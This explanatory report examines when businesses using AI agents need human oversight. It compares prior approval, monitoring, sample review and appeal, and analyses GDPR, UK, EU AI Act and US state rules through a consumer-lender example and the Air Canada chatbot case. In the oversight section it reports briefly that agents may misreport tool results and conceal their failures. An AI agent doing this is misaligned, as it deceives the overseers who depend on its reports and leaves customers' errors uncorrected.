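# When AI agents in business need human oversight: legal, ethical and customer-harm grounds, and how to tell them from institutional reluctance

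## AI agents in business and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement by which people can watch, check, stop, change or reverse what the system does. Banks and insurers have needed some form of it since they began using software to score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. Oversight has become more urgent since 2025, when firms began to use AI agents in large numbers. An agent can write to a customer, change a record or move money without an employee being involved. Firms must therefore decide when an employee should approve an agent's work, watch it, check it afterwards or hear a complaint about it.

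A firm may keep a person in the process because a law requires it, because there is an ethical reason for a human to decide, or because a reviewer could prevent a mistake that might harm customers. Firms also do so out of habit, or because a manager fears blame. These cases look the same from outside, since each places an employee somewhere between the agent and the customer. Telling them apart starts with what the agent does and what a person can still do about it at each point.

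### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer, and the one that built it is its provider. A bank that runs a customer-service agent on a model it rents from Anthropic is the deployer of that agent. The deployer makes most decisions about oversight, including which tools the agent has and which staff oversee it.

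A borrower writes to a consumer lender, a firm that lends to individuals, to say that they missed a payment, were charged a fee for it and cannot afford next month's instalment. A scoring model would only turn the borrower's account history into a number, such as the probability of default. A wrong number would affect the borrower only once an employee or another program used it. A chatbot would explain the fee and describe how to ask for lower payments, and its mistakes would do harm when the borrower relied on them. An agent could look up the account, reverse the fee in the ledger, grant or refuse the lower payments and send a letter confirming the outcome.

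Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. With a scoring model, somebody had to turn the prediction into a decision and execute it, so a person was often involved even if nobody had planned for oversight. An agent can carry out all four stages by itself, so the deployer now has to add human involvement deliberately and pay for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

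Agents also change the overseer's job. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a person who checks a risk score has one output to judge. A chatbot's answer is harder to check because a long text often has no single correct version to compare it with. An agent adds intermediate steps, which it generates faster than anyone can meaningfully review. It may call a real tool with the wrong parameters or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. If the lender's agent opens the wrong customer's account, for example, the refund it calculates and the letter it writes may both be correct for that account. An employee who read only the letter would then miss the mistake.

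### Four forms of oversight

Forms of human oversight differ mainly in when a person intervenes, which can be before an action takes effect, while the agent is running, after the action, or when somebody objects. The timing determines whether the person can prevent an error or only repair it.

**Prior approval** means that a person must agree before the agent's action takes effect. The agent prepares a refund, for example, and it waits in a queue until an employee releases or rejects it. An attentive reviewer can stop even an irreversible error before it affects the customer, and no other form of oversight offers that for every action. If the agent proposes N actions and each takes t minutes to check, review takes N × t minutes, and every customer also waits for the queue to clear, sometimes overnight or over a weekend. Long tasks add to the load, since one request may involve a dozen steps.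 Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving such prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A deployer can reduce the load by asking for approval only at the step that has consequences, though the reviewer then sees less of how the agent got there. Prior approval also covers only the actions an agent proposes. If the agent wrongly concludes that no refund is due, the reviewer never sees the case unless the firm sends refusals for approval as well.

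Under **live monitoring**, the agent acts alone while a person watches and can step in, so the customer does not have to wait. The watcher can halt a task that is going wrong, or stop the agent from repeating a mistake on the next hundred accounts. But a payment that leaves within a second is too fast to stop, and the firm can only try to get it back. Someone has to watch for as long as the agent runs, largely regardless of how much it does, and monitoring stops working once the agent acts too fast for a person to follow.

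Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting a default setting that requires approval for everything. The evidence also comes from people who watch an agent work on their own files and can usually undo the result, whereas a lender's employee would be watching actions that affect other people.

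**Sample review** means that a person checks a selection of the agent's actions after they have taken effect, so it cannot prevent the errors it finds. The reviewer can put right the cases in the sample, and the firm can then correct the agent's instructions so that the error does not recur. Customers outside the sample who suffered the same error get no remedy unless the firm looks for them. The firm chooses what fraction of actions to check. Checking one in twenty takes a twentieth of the staff time that prior approval requires, and customers do not have to wait for a review.

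The size of the sample affects which errors a reviewer is likely to find. If an error affects a share p of actions and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error in 1% of actions, a sample of 100 gives a 63% chance and a sample of 300 gives 95%, provided the reviewer recognises the error on sight. A rare but severe error can go unsampled for months. The reviewer also needs a log of the agent's tool use because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures.

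**Human appeal** lets an affected person have the outcome reconsidered by a human who has the power to change it. It can correct a decision only after it is made, and only if someone contests it. A borrower, for example, has to know that there was a decision, suspect that it was wrong and have the energy to contest it, while a customer whom the agent treated too generously will not complain. Appeals take staff time only when a decision is disputed, but each one takes a good deal, because an employee has to reopen the file and hear the customer out, and the customer has to wait. The one advantage of appeal over the other forms of oversight is that it brings in facts that neither the agent nor a reviewer had, such as an illness or a lost job missing from the account data.

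Firms can combine these forms, and the guidance on agents calls for choosing among them case by case. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists approval checkpoints, monitoring of a running agent and review in batches, and links the choice to an action's risk and how easily it can be reversed. Software limits are separate from human oversight, though they reduce how much a person has to oversee. For example, a payment tool that rejects any refund above a certain sum restricts the agent without anyone overseeing it at that moment.

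### How far firms let agents act

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's news report on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year.

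| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a human must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms run more than one type of agent. The last row represents two of the 105 firms. The 22% in the row above covers only firms whose agents need prior approval for some actions, so it isn't the share of firms with any human oversight. A person may also watch an agent that works within predefined rules or sample its work, but that category doesn't show whether anyone does. Some of these agents may have no oversight, since DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and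 a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

Firms are more cautious about using agents when the stakes are higher. About 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. For sensitive acts such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% used agents or planned to in the coming year.

The regulators caution that the results are evidence about the firms that took part and do not give a comprehensive picture of the sector. Nearly half of the respondents did not complete the part with the questions on agents. If firms with more AI experience were more likely to finish it, the 80% figure is too high for British finance as a whole. Wording matters at least as much. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, which found that 62%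 of financial services firms had agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. The 93% could be consistent with the regulators' 2% if the Alliance's report counts agents that follow set rules or stop for approval as autonomous. Figures for autonomous agents are hard to interpret without knowing which actions the agents may take alone.

Outside finance, Anthropic has studied individual agent actions rather than surveying firms. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Each call was a single use of a tool by an agent that a customer had built on Claude. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was more common on the simplest tasks (87% of calls) than on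 highly complex ones (67%), probably in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

These numbers need careful interpretation because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not see any review that happened later in a customer's own systems. Anthropic also gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, the everyday work of a customer-service agent belongs in the 0.8%.

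*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, similarly reports that 68% of deployed agents run for fewer than ten steps before a human has to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of its 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes this restraint to the unreliability of the models of the time. Models have improved since, and usage figures cannot show whether unreliability is still what holds firms back.

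### One lender, three tasks

The lender from the earlier example can now serve as a test case. Its agent talks to borrowers by chat and email and has three tasks:

- (a) It answers questions about charges. It reads the account and the fee schedule and writes a reply.
- (b) It refunds fees of up to £50. It decides whether a fee was wrong or unduly harsh and, if so, instructs the ledger to return the money. The refund tool rejects anything larger.
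- (c) It grants or refuses requests for payment relief, meaning lower or postponed instalments for a borrower in difficulty. It collects details of income and spending, decides, changes the repayment schedule and informs the borrower.

Task (a) would be unusual among the firms in the British survey, though 16% already let agents communicate with customers. Tasks (b) and (c) are among the sensitive acts for which at most 9% use agents or plan to.

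The tasks also affect one another. One message from a borrower can trigger all three within a minute, and an error in the first may determine what happens in the others. If the agent wrongly tells the borrower that a late fee was correct, the borrower may never ask for a refund, and the employee assigned to approve refunds would never see the case. Having a person check every step would catch more of these errors, but every question about a £12 charge would have to wait in a queue. If no person were involved, a borrower who had just lost a job could argue only with the agent. Which of the three tasks needs a person, when, and why?

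## Laws that require a human

Few laws require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Most of the rules people have in mind when they call for "a human in the loop" require something narrower. Some reserve a decision for a human, so an agent may prepare the case but not decide it. Others let software decide but entitle the affected person to a human review on request. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers to ensure that people can watch, overrule and stop certain systems. A few newer consumer laws require only that a customer can reach a person.

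Each legal requirement gives staff a different role. When the law reserves a decision for a human, it in effect requires prior approval, and a right to review is a form of human appeal. The AI Act mostly lets the firm choose the form of oversight. A right to reach a person lets a customer speak to an employee, but this is not oversight if the employee has no power over the outcome.

### A human who decides

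The clearest examples come from American health insurance. Before an insurer pays for a treatment, it may check whether the treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review. Several states now allow only clinicians to refuse payment on this ground, or limit how insurers may use software in these refusals.

| State law | Main rule | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed physician or other competent professional must decide | 1 January 2025 |
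| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" | 1 September 2025 |
| Nebraska, Legislative Bill 77 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2026 |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | A medical director must review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment | 1 July 2026 |

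The wording of each law determines how much an agent may do. In Nebraska an agent could assess the file and recommend a denial, as long as the clinician has some further basis for it. The Texas wording is stricter, because if a reviewer adopts an agent's recommendation, the agent has arguably made part of the determination. Arizona requires the medical director to review each denial individually, whether the recommendation came from software or a nurse.

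These prohibitions concern refusals, delays and cuts, so an insurer can generally let software approve a treatment. This fits the risk, since a wrong refusal may harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The laws also don't cover refusals that need no clinical judgment, such as refusing a claim on a lapsed policy. Many American employers fund their staff's health plans themselves, and federal law on employee benefits largely displaces state insurance rules for those plans. The law could therefore require a physician to decide one patient's case but not another's, even when the same agent handles both and the treatment and evidence are identical.

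The EU's 2024 directive on platform work similarly requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a courier, driver or anyone else who finds work through a digital platform. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. An agent may still make everyday job assignments, but the directive requires platforms to supervise and explain their automated systems.

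### Article 22 of the GDPR

The broadest European rule often works in practice as a right to human review, although it appears to reserve decisions for humans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there.

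A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. An EU lender may therefore let an agent refuse a loan if one of these conditions is met, but it needs an employee who can reopen the case. A firm may fully automate a decision that uses sensitive data, such as health information, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law.

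Article 22 does not cover an agent that explains a charge, because an explanation is not a decision. It also does not protect companies, so it does not cover an agent that refuses trade credit to a limited company, however much harm the refusal does.

**When a score is a decision.** On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited firms' ability to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score or recommendation and an employee sign off the result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described the method in outline, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

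The Court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on it to conclude, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not learn how the score worked, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would owe no explanation. The judgment also established that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

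An employee's name on an agent's decision is therefore not enough. Suppose an agent assesses loan applications and staff release its proposals, nearly always unchanged. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the agent's assessment may already be the decision. Arguing that SCHUFA involved two companies rather than one is unlikely to help the lender much, because its own decision is still solely automated if the reviewer plays no real part. The lender would do better to give its staff a real decision to make, or to rely openly on an exception and provide the review that comes with it.

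In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would turn the right not to face automated decisions into a provision that lists when they are permitted. European data protection authorities have interpreted the contract exception narrowly, so a firm struggles to call automation "necessary" if an employee could do the job with less intrusion. Under the proposal, the availability of a human alternative would no longer count against the firm.

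EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states have accepted part of that objection. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions but keeps the looser meaning of "necessary". The preamble to the May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explains that a firm may automate a decision that a human could also take, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

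The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament has not yet adopted its own. A joint draft by two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. Until they finish, the 2018 wording applies.

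A firm designing its oversight now does not need to wait for the outcome of the proposed amendment. The Commission's proposal would keep the existing duty to provide human intervention, and the Council's May draft restates that duty. The amendment would make it easier for an agent to make the first decision, but an affected customer could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

### A human who reviews on request

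Britain has already gone further than the EU proposes to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions about people made with "no meaningful human involvement". A firm may now make most of these decisions without proving that automation is necessary for a contract or that the person consented, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

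The old presumption still applies to sensitive data. If a significant decision is based even partly on health information, for example, a British firm may fully automate it only with explicit consent or under a narrow public-interest condition. For all other data, the law now requires human involvement after the decision rather than before it. The new articles do not cover insignificant decisions, such as which of two equivalent appointment times a customer gets.

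The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, creates a stronger right to review for consumer credit. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can obtain an explanation of the assessment from a human, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, but this right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, even if an employee approves the agent's work. It does not extend to an agent that handles complaints about a loan already granted.

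In the United States, no general federal law gives such a right, and state laws differ. California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The regulations are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they apply to businesses above its size thresholds. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not advertising. Much consumer lending is also excluded in practice, because the privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

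Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI act in 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205), due to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to the end of June and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower statute, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance, healthcare and lending. A consumer can ask for a meaningful human review only after an adverse outcome, and the deployer must provide one only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

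That qualification could matter a good deal. A lender that refuses ten people a month could hardly call it unreasonable to review each refusal, but one that refuses ten thousand might try. Neither the GDPR nor the British rules allow a similar excuse based on cost.

### A system that humans can oversee

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates systems rather than single decisions. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 26 gives their deployers the duty to staff it. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Those that matter most to ordinary businesses are:

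- recruiting and selecting staff, and decisions about promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance;
- assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The list also includes uses in education, public benefits, critical infrastructure and biometrics. A system with a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, for instance by evaluating their finances or behaviour. Selling shoes, rebooking flights and answering questions about bills are not on the list, so Article 14 does not apply to an agent that does only these things.

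These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an AI omnibus postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the omnibus final approval in June. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery. For most private deployers, a transitional rule applies the Act's duties to high-risk systems already in use only once their design changes significantly. Firms often replace the models behind their agents, so few should count on this rule for long.

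Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system safely. The European Commission's online guide to the Act carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026 on its page *Article 14*.

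None of this creates a general duty to approve every action. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", a phrase that would have little purpose if every high-risk system needed the same, most expensive form of oversight. The overseer's powers must likewise be "appropriate and proportionate". Because these are powers, a person who must be able to override an output need not confirm each one. The power to reverse an output also implies that some outputs take effect before anyone intervenes.

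The fifth paragraph of Article 14 also supports the reading that the article does not require human approval of every output. When a system identifies people remotely by face or other biometric traits, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Here the legislators wanted approval before action and said so explicitly. If Article 14 already required approval of every output, this paragraph would only have needed to add the second person. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

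Article 14 does not generally require prior approval, but it may for some actions. All three factors weigh in favour of stricter oversight when an agent acts alone in a high-stakes setting. If an action cannot be reversed, a person may have to intervene beforehand for the oversight to be effective. Sample review alone also looks weak for a high-risk system, since oversight has to work while the system is in use. A lender that checked a few credit refusals every quarter, and had nobody able to stop the agent in between, would struggle to show that it complied.

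The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in that role. Deployers must also use the system as the provider instructs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. Deployers can otherwise organise their staff as they choose to carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already set by financial law.

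The Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, but with agents one organisation may be both. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that rents a general-purpose model and builds its own credit agent on it could therefore be both provider and deployer of the high-risk system. It would then have to design the oversight measures itself rather than just follow a supplier's manual.

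These articles give individuals less than Article 22 does. Article 26 entitles people to know that a high-risk system is making or assisting a decision about them, but not to talk to a human. Employees may get more from other laws, since the Act allows national rules that favour workers, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The two regimes also need different skills from staff. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* (Andrews), the AI policy researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that firms take cues from the GDPR, which already requires human intervention in automated decisions. A team that handles GDPR reviews knows how to reopen a case and listen to the person affected, but it sees cases one at a time, after a complaint. An Article 14 overseer has to notice when a system starts to go wrong across many cases, including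 cases nobody complains about.

### A human whom customers can reach

Spain has the most developed law on access to a person. Its customer service act (Law 10/2025 of 26 December 2025) gives firms until 28 December 2026 to adapt. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecoms. These firms may not use answering machines or similar automated tools as their only customer service channel, and customers must be able to ask for a human. On calls, 95% of requests for a person should be answered within three minutes on average.

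The Spanish act does not stop an agent from deciding the matter the customer is calling about. An electricity company could let an agent refuse a refund and still comply, provided that the customer can then reach an employee. But the customer needs an employee who can grant the refund, because one who can only repeat the agent's decision offers no appeal.

An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance (Directive 2023/2673) gives consumers a more specific right from 19 June 2026. If a trader uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the consumer can request a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must use the same language as the pre-contract information. The right is about understanding the product, so it does not entitle the consumer to have a refusal reconsidered. It also does not apply where product-specific EU laws have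 their own rules on explanations, so it is less relevant to consumer loans.

In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell callers at the start of a customer service call if they are talking to an AI, and to transfer them on request to a human in the United States. It also aims to discourage firms from moving call-centre work abroad. A firm offering excellent human service from Manila would not satisfy the bill, so part of its purpose is to protect jobs rather than callers.

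Many firms will find these laws cheaper to comply with than the others, since most already have some staff who answer customers. These laws also cover problems that rules about decisions don't. For example, a borrower who has misunderstood an AI agent's explanation of a fee has no decision to contest, but can still ask a person to explain the fee.

### The lender's three tasks under these rules

The consumer lender in the running example is British, so UK rules apply first. EU law becomes relevant if it also lends to people in an EU country. Neither UK nor EU law permits or forbids the lender's agent as a whole, so each of the agent's tasks needs its own analysis.

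**Answering questions about charges.** Task (a) involves no decision under the UK GDPR or Article 22, and it is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. None of the laws covered here requires an employee to check the agent's replies. Britain has no general statute like Spain's guaranteeing customers a human in customer service. If the lender operated in Spain, it would have to check whether the Spanish act covers it, either because of its size or through the act's provisions on financial services, and how those provisions fit with the sector's own complaint rules.

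When the agent tells a borrower that a disputed fee is correct, the reply is formally an answer, but it settles the dispute just as refusing a refund would. A lender that classified the exchange as mere information would leave the cases the borrower loses out of its legal analysis.

**Refunding fees of up to £50.** In task (b) the agent makes a decision alone, but it is unclear whether the effect is large enough. For most borrowers, gaining or losing £12 is not comparable to being refused a loan, which suggests that the decision isn't significant. It may still count, because a decision with legal effects counts whatever the sum, and European data protection authorities have included effects on a person's rights under a contract. If the contract did not allow the fee, refusing a refund denies the borrower money that the lender owes. A goodwill refund of a fee that was properly due doesn't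 raise this issue, because the borrower had no right to the refund.

Letting any borrower who is refused a refund ask an employee to review the decision is simpler than sorting refunds into these two kinds, which would probably cost the lender more than it saved. This option satisfies the UK safeguards on human intervention and contest, if they apply, but the lender would still have to tell borrowers about the automated decision and how to challenge it. The law does not require a human to approve each refund in advance, whether or not those safeguards apply. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include fee refunds, unless the agent bases the refund on an assessment of the borrower's creditworthiness.

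**Granting or refusing payment relief.** The law is most relevant to task (c). A refusal may push someone who has lost a job into default, which is hard to call insignificant. In Britain, the lender may let the agent decide but must tell the borrower about the decision and provide a human who can reconsider it. These duties apply to grants as well as refusals. A borrower might get lower instalments over a longer term, pay more interest as a result, and want to contest that.

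In this example, the law may require a human before the action takes effect only if the agent considers the borrower's health. People who ask for relief often explain why they have fallen behind, and the reason may be an illness. If the agent takes that into account, its decision rests partly on sensitive data, and the lender will usually need the borrower's explicit consent to leave the decision to the agent. Without consent, an employee has to be meaningfully involved in the decision. The lender cannot easily avoid this by instructing the agent to ignore the illness, since it may be the best reason to grant relief.

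For borrowers in the EU, the lender would also need an exception under Article 22 before it automated the task. Explicit consent is the safer choice while the meaning of "necessary" is disputed, but consent is valid only if the borrower is free to withhold it. The lender would therefore have to offer a human decision to anyone who preferred one, and could not penalize that choice, for instance by making them wait for weeks.

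From December 2027, the AI Act would add requirements only if an agent that grants relief is evaluating creditworthiness. The agent looks at income and spending to judge what a person can afford to repay, which is close to a credit assessment. But the loan already exists, and the agent is deciding how to manage a difficulty rather than whether to lend. The Act more clearly applies if the relief is a new loan that replaces the old one, because the lender then has to assess the borrower's ability to repay. The Consumer Credit Directive's right to a human review would then apply too.

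If the agent is high-risk, the exemption for narrow tasks won't apply, because evaluating a borrower's finances is profiling. The lender would need a trained person who has the authority to overrule the agent and can stop it while it is running. The lender could still choose whether that person approves each refusal or monitors the agent as it works.

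## Laws that hold the firm responsible but leave oversight to it

Firms that have a person check their AI agents' work often say that regulation requires it. Where no law reserves the decision for a human or guarantees a human review, they usually mean that the firm is responsible for whatever the agent does. If a lender's agent misleads a borrower about a fee, the lender must compensate the borrower and answer to the regulator. That liability doesn't settle whether an employee should have read the message before it was sent.

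A firm that is liable when its agent breaks the law should try to prevent breaches. That justifies making an employee approve what the agent does only if approval prevents breaches better, for the time and money it takes, than anything else the firm could do. The alternatives include testing the agent before launch, restricting its tools and checking its work afterwards. Approval is sometimes the best option, but people who argue for it on grounds of liability rarely compare it with the others.

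Employers have long had this kind of liability. A bank is responsible for what its call-centre staff tell customers, but no supervisor approves each sentence before the customer hears it. Instead, the bank trains its staff, limits what they can refund without permission and listens to a sample of calls. An AI agent that misunderstands a rule may misinform everyone who asks that day, whereas an employee would misinform only the callers on one phone line. The firm therefore has to find an agent's errors sooner, and requiring a person to approve its answers helps only if that person notices the errors.

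### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The case that lawyers cite most often on this point began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and later applied for the difference, a few hundred dollars. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy.

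Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt turned it down and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.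 In February 2024, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Rivers did not hold that an employee should have read the reply before Moffatt saw it. The airline could have taken reasonable care in other ways, such as testing the chatbot on questions about its fares or having it quote the policy page instead of paraphrasing it. But Air Canada could hardly show that it had done anything like this, because it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, but the airline's defence seems very unlikely to do better elsewhere.

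The sum can be used to estimate how much human approval the airline's liability alone would justify. Suppose that one reply in 200 is wrong and that a reviewer catches four in five of those errors. If every wrong reply that reached a customer cost the airline C$812, approval would save it C$3.25 per reply, enough to pay for five minutes of an employee's time at C$39 an hour. But most customers who get a wrong answer never bring a claim. If one in twenty did, the saving would fall to 16 cents per reply, enough to pay for about 15 seconds.

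A person handled Moffatt's refund request and applied the written policy correctly. Air Canada needed an employee with the authority to honour what the chatbot had promised. Honouring it would have cost about C$650 and avoided the hearing.

### The CMA's "human in the loop"

In Britain, a compliance officer who wants a human to approve an agent's work can quote the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, includes the instruction "Make sure there is a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent is making correct decisions. On its own, this sounds like a requirement for prior approval.

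The rest of the guidance makes that reading hard to defend. The instruction comes under a heading about monitoring how agents perform, and in the next sentence the CMA calls for "regular human oversight". It then gives four examples: an agent that runs a marketing campaign, one that processes refund requests, one that answers customer service queries and one that finds customers the cheapest deal. For each, it asks for regular review by someone with appropriate experience. For refunds, this person should review exchanges with consumers and check that the agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request, the time limits and the amounts due. For customer queries, the person should also look at complaints and feedback, which can only exist after customers have received their answers.

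The CMA's proposed remedy also fits sample review better than prior approval. For example, if the reviewer finds that the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy, the firm should quickly refine the agent's prompts and workflows. The example does not involve holding any refund decision until someone has read it. In *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the law firm Reed Smith likewise summarises the expectation as regular human-led reviews of performance.

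The CMA leaves the firm to decide what "regularly" means, but says speed matters most when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Quarterly checks would therefore seem too infrequent for a lender whose agent talks to thousands of borrowers in financial difficulty. The CMA also expects firms to test agents before deploying them, and warns that firms that don't may break the law.

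The guidance is not law. The fines, which can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, are for breaches of consumer protection law, such as misleading customers or obstructing their statutory rights. A firm therefore breaks the law if its agent misleads customers, even if an employee approved every message, but it does not become liable for a fine merely because nobody reviewed chats in which the agent treated customers lawfully. Ignoring the guidance would still be unwise, because after a breach the firm would have to explain why it had not taken the precautions its regulator published.

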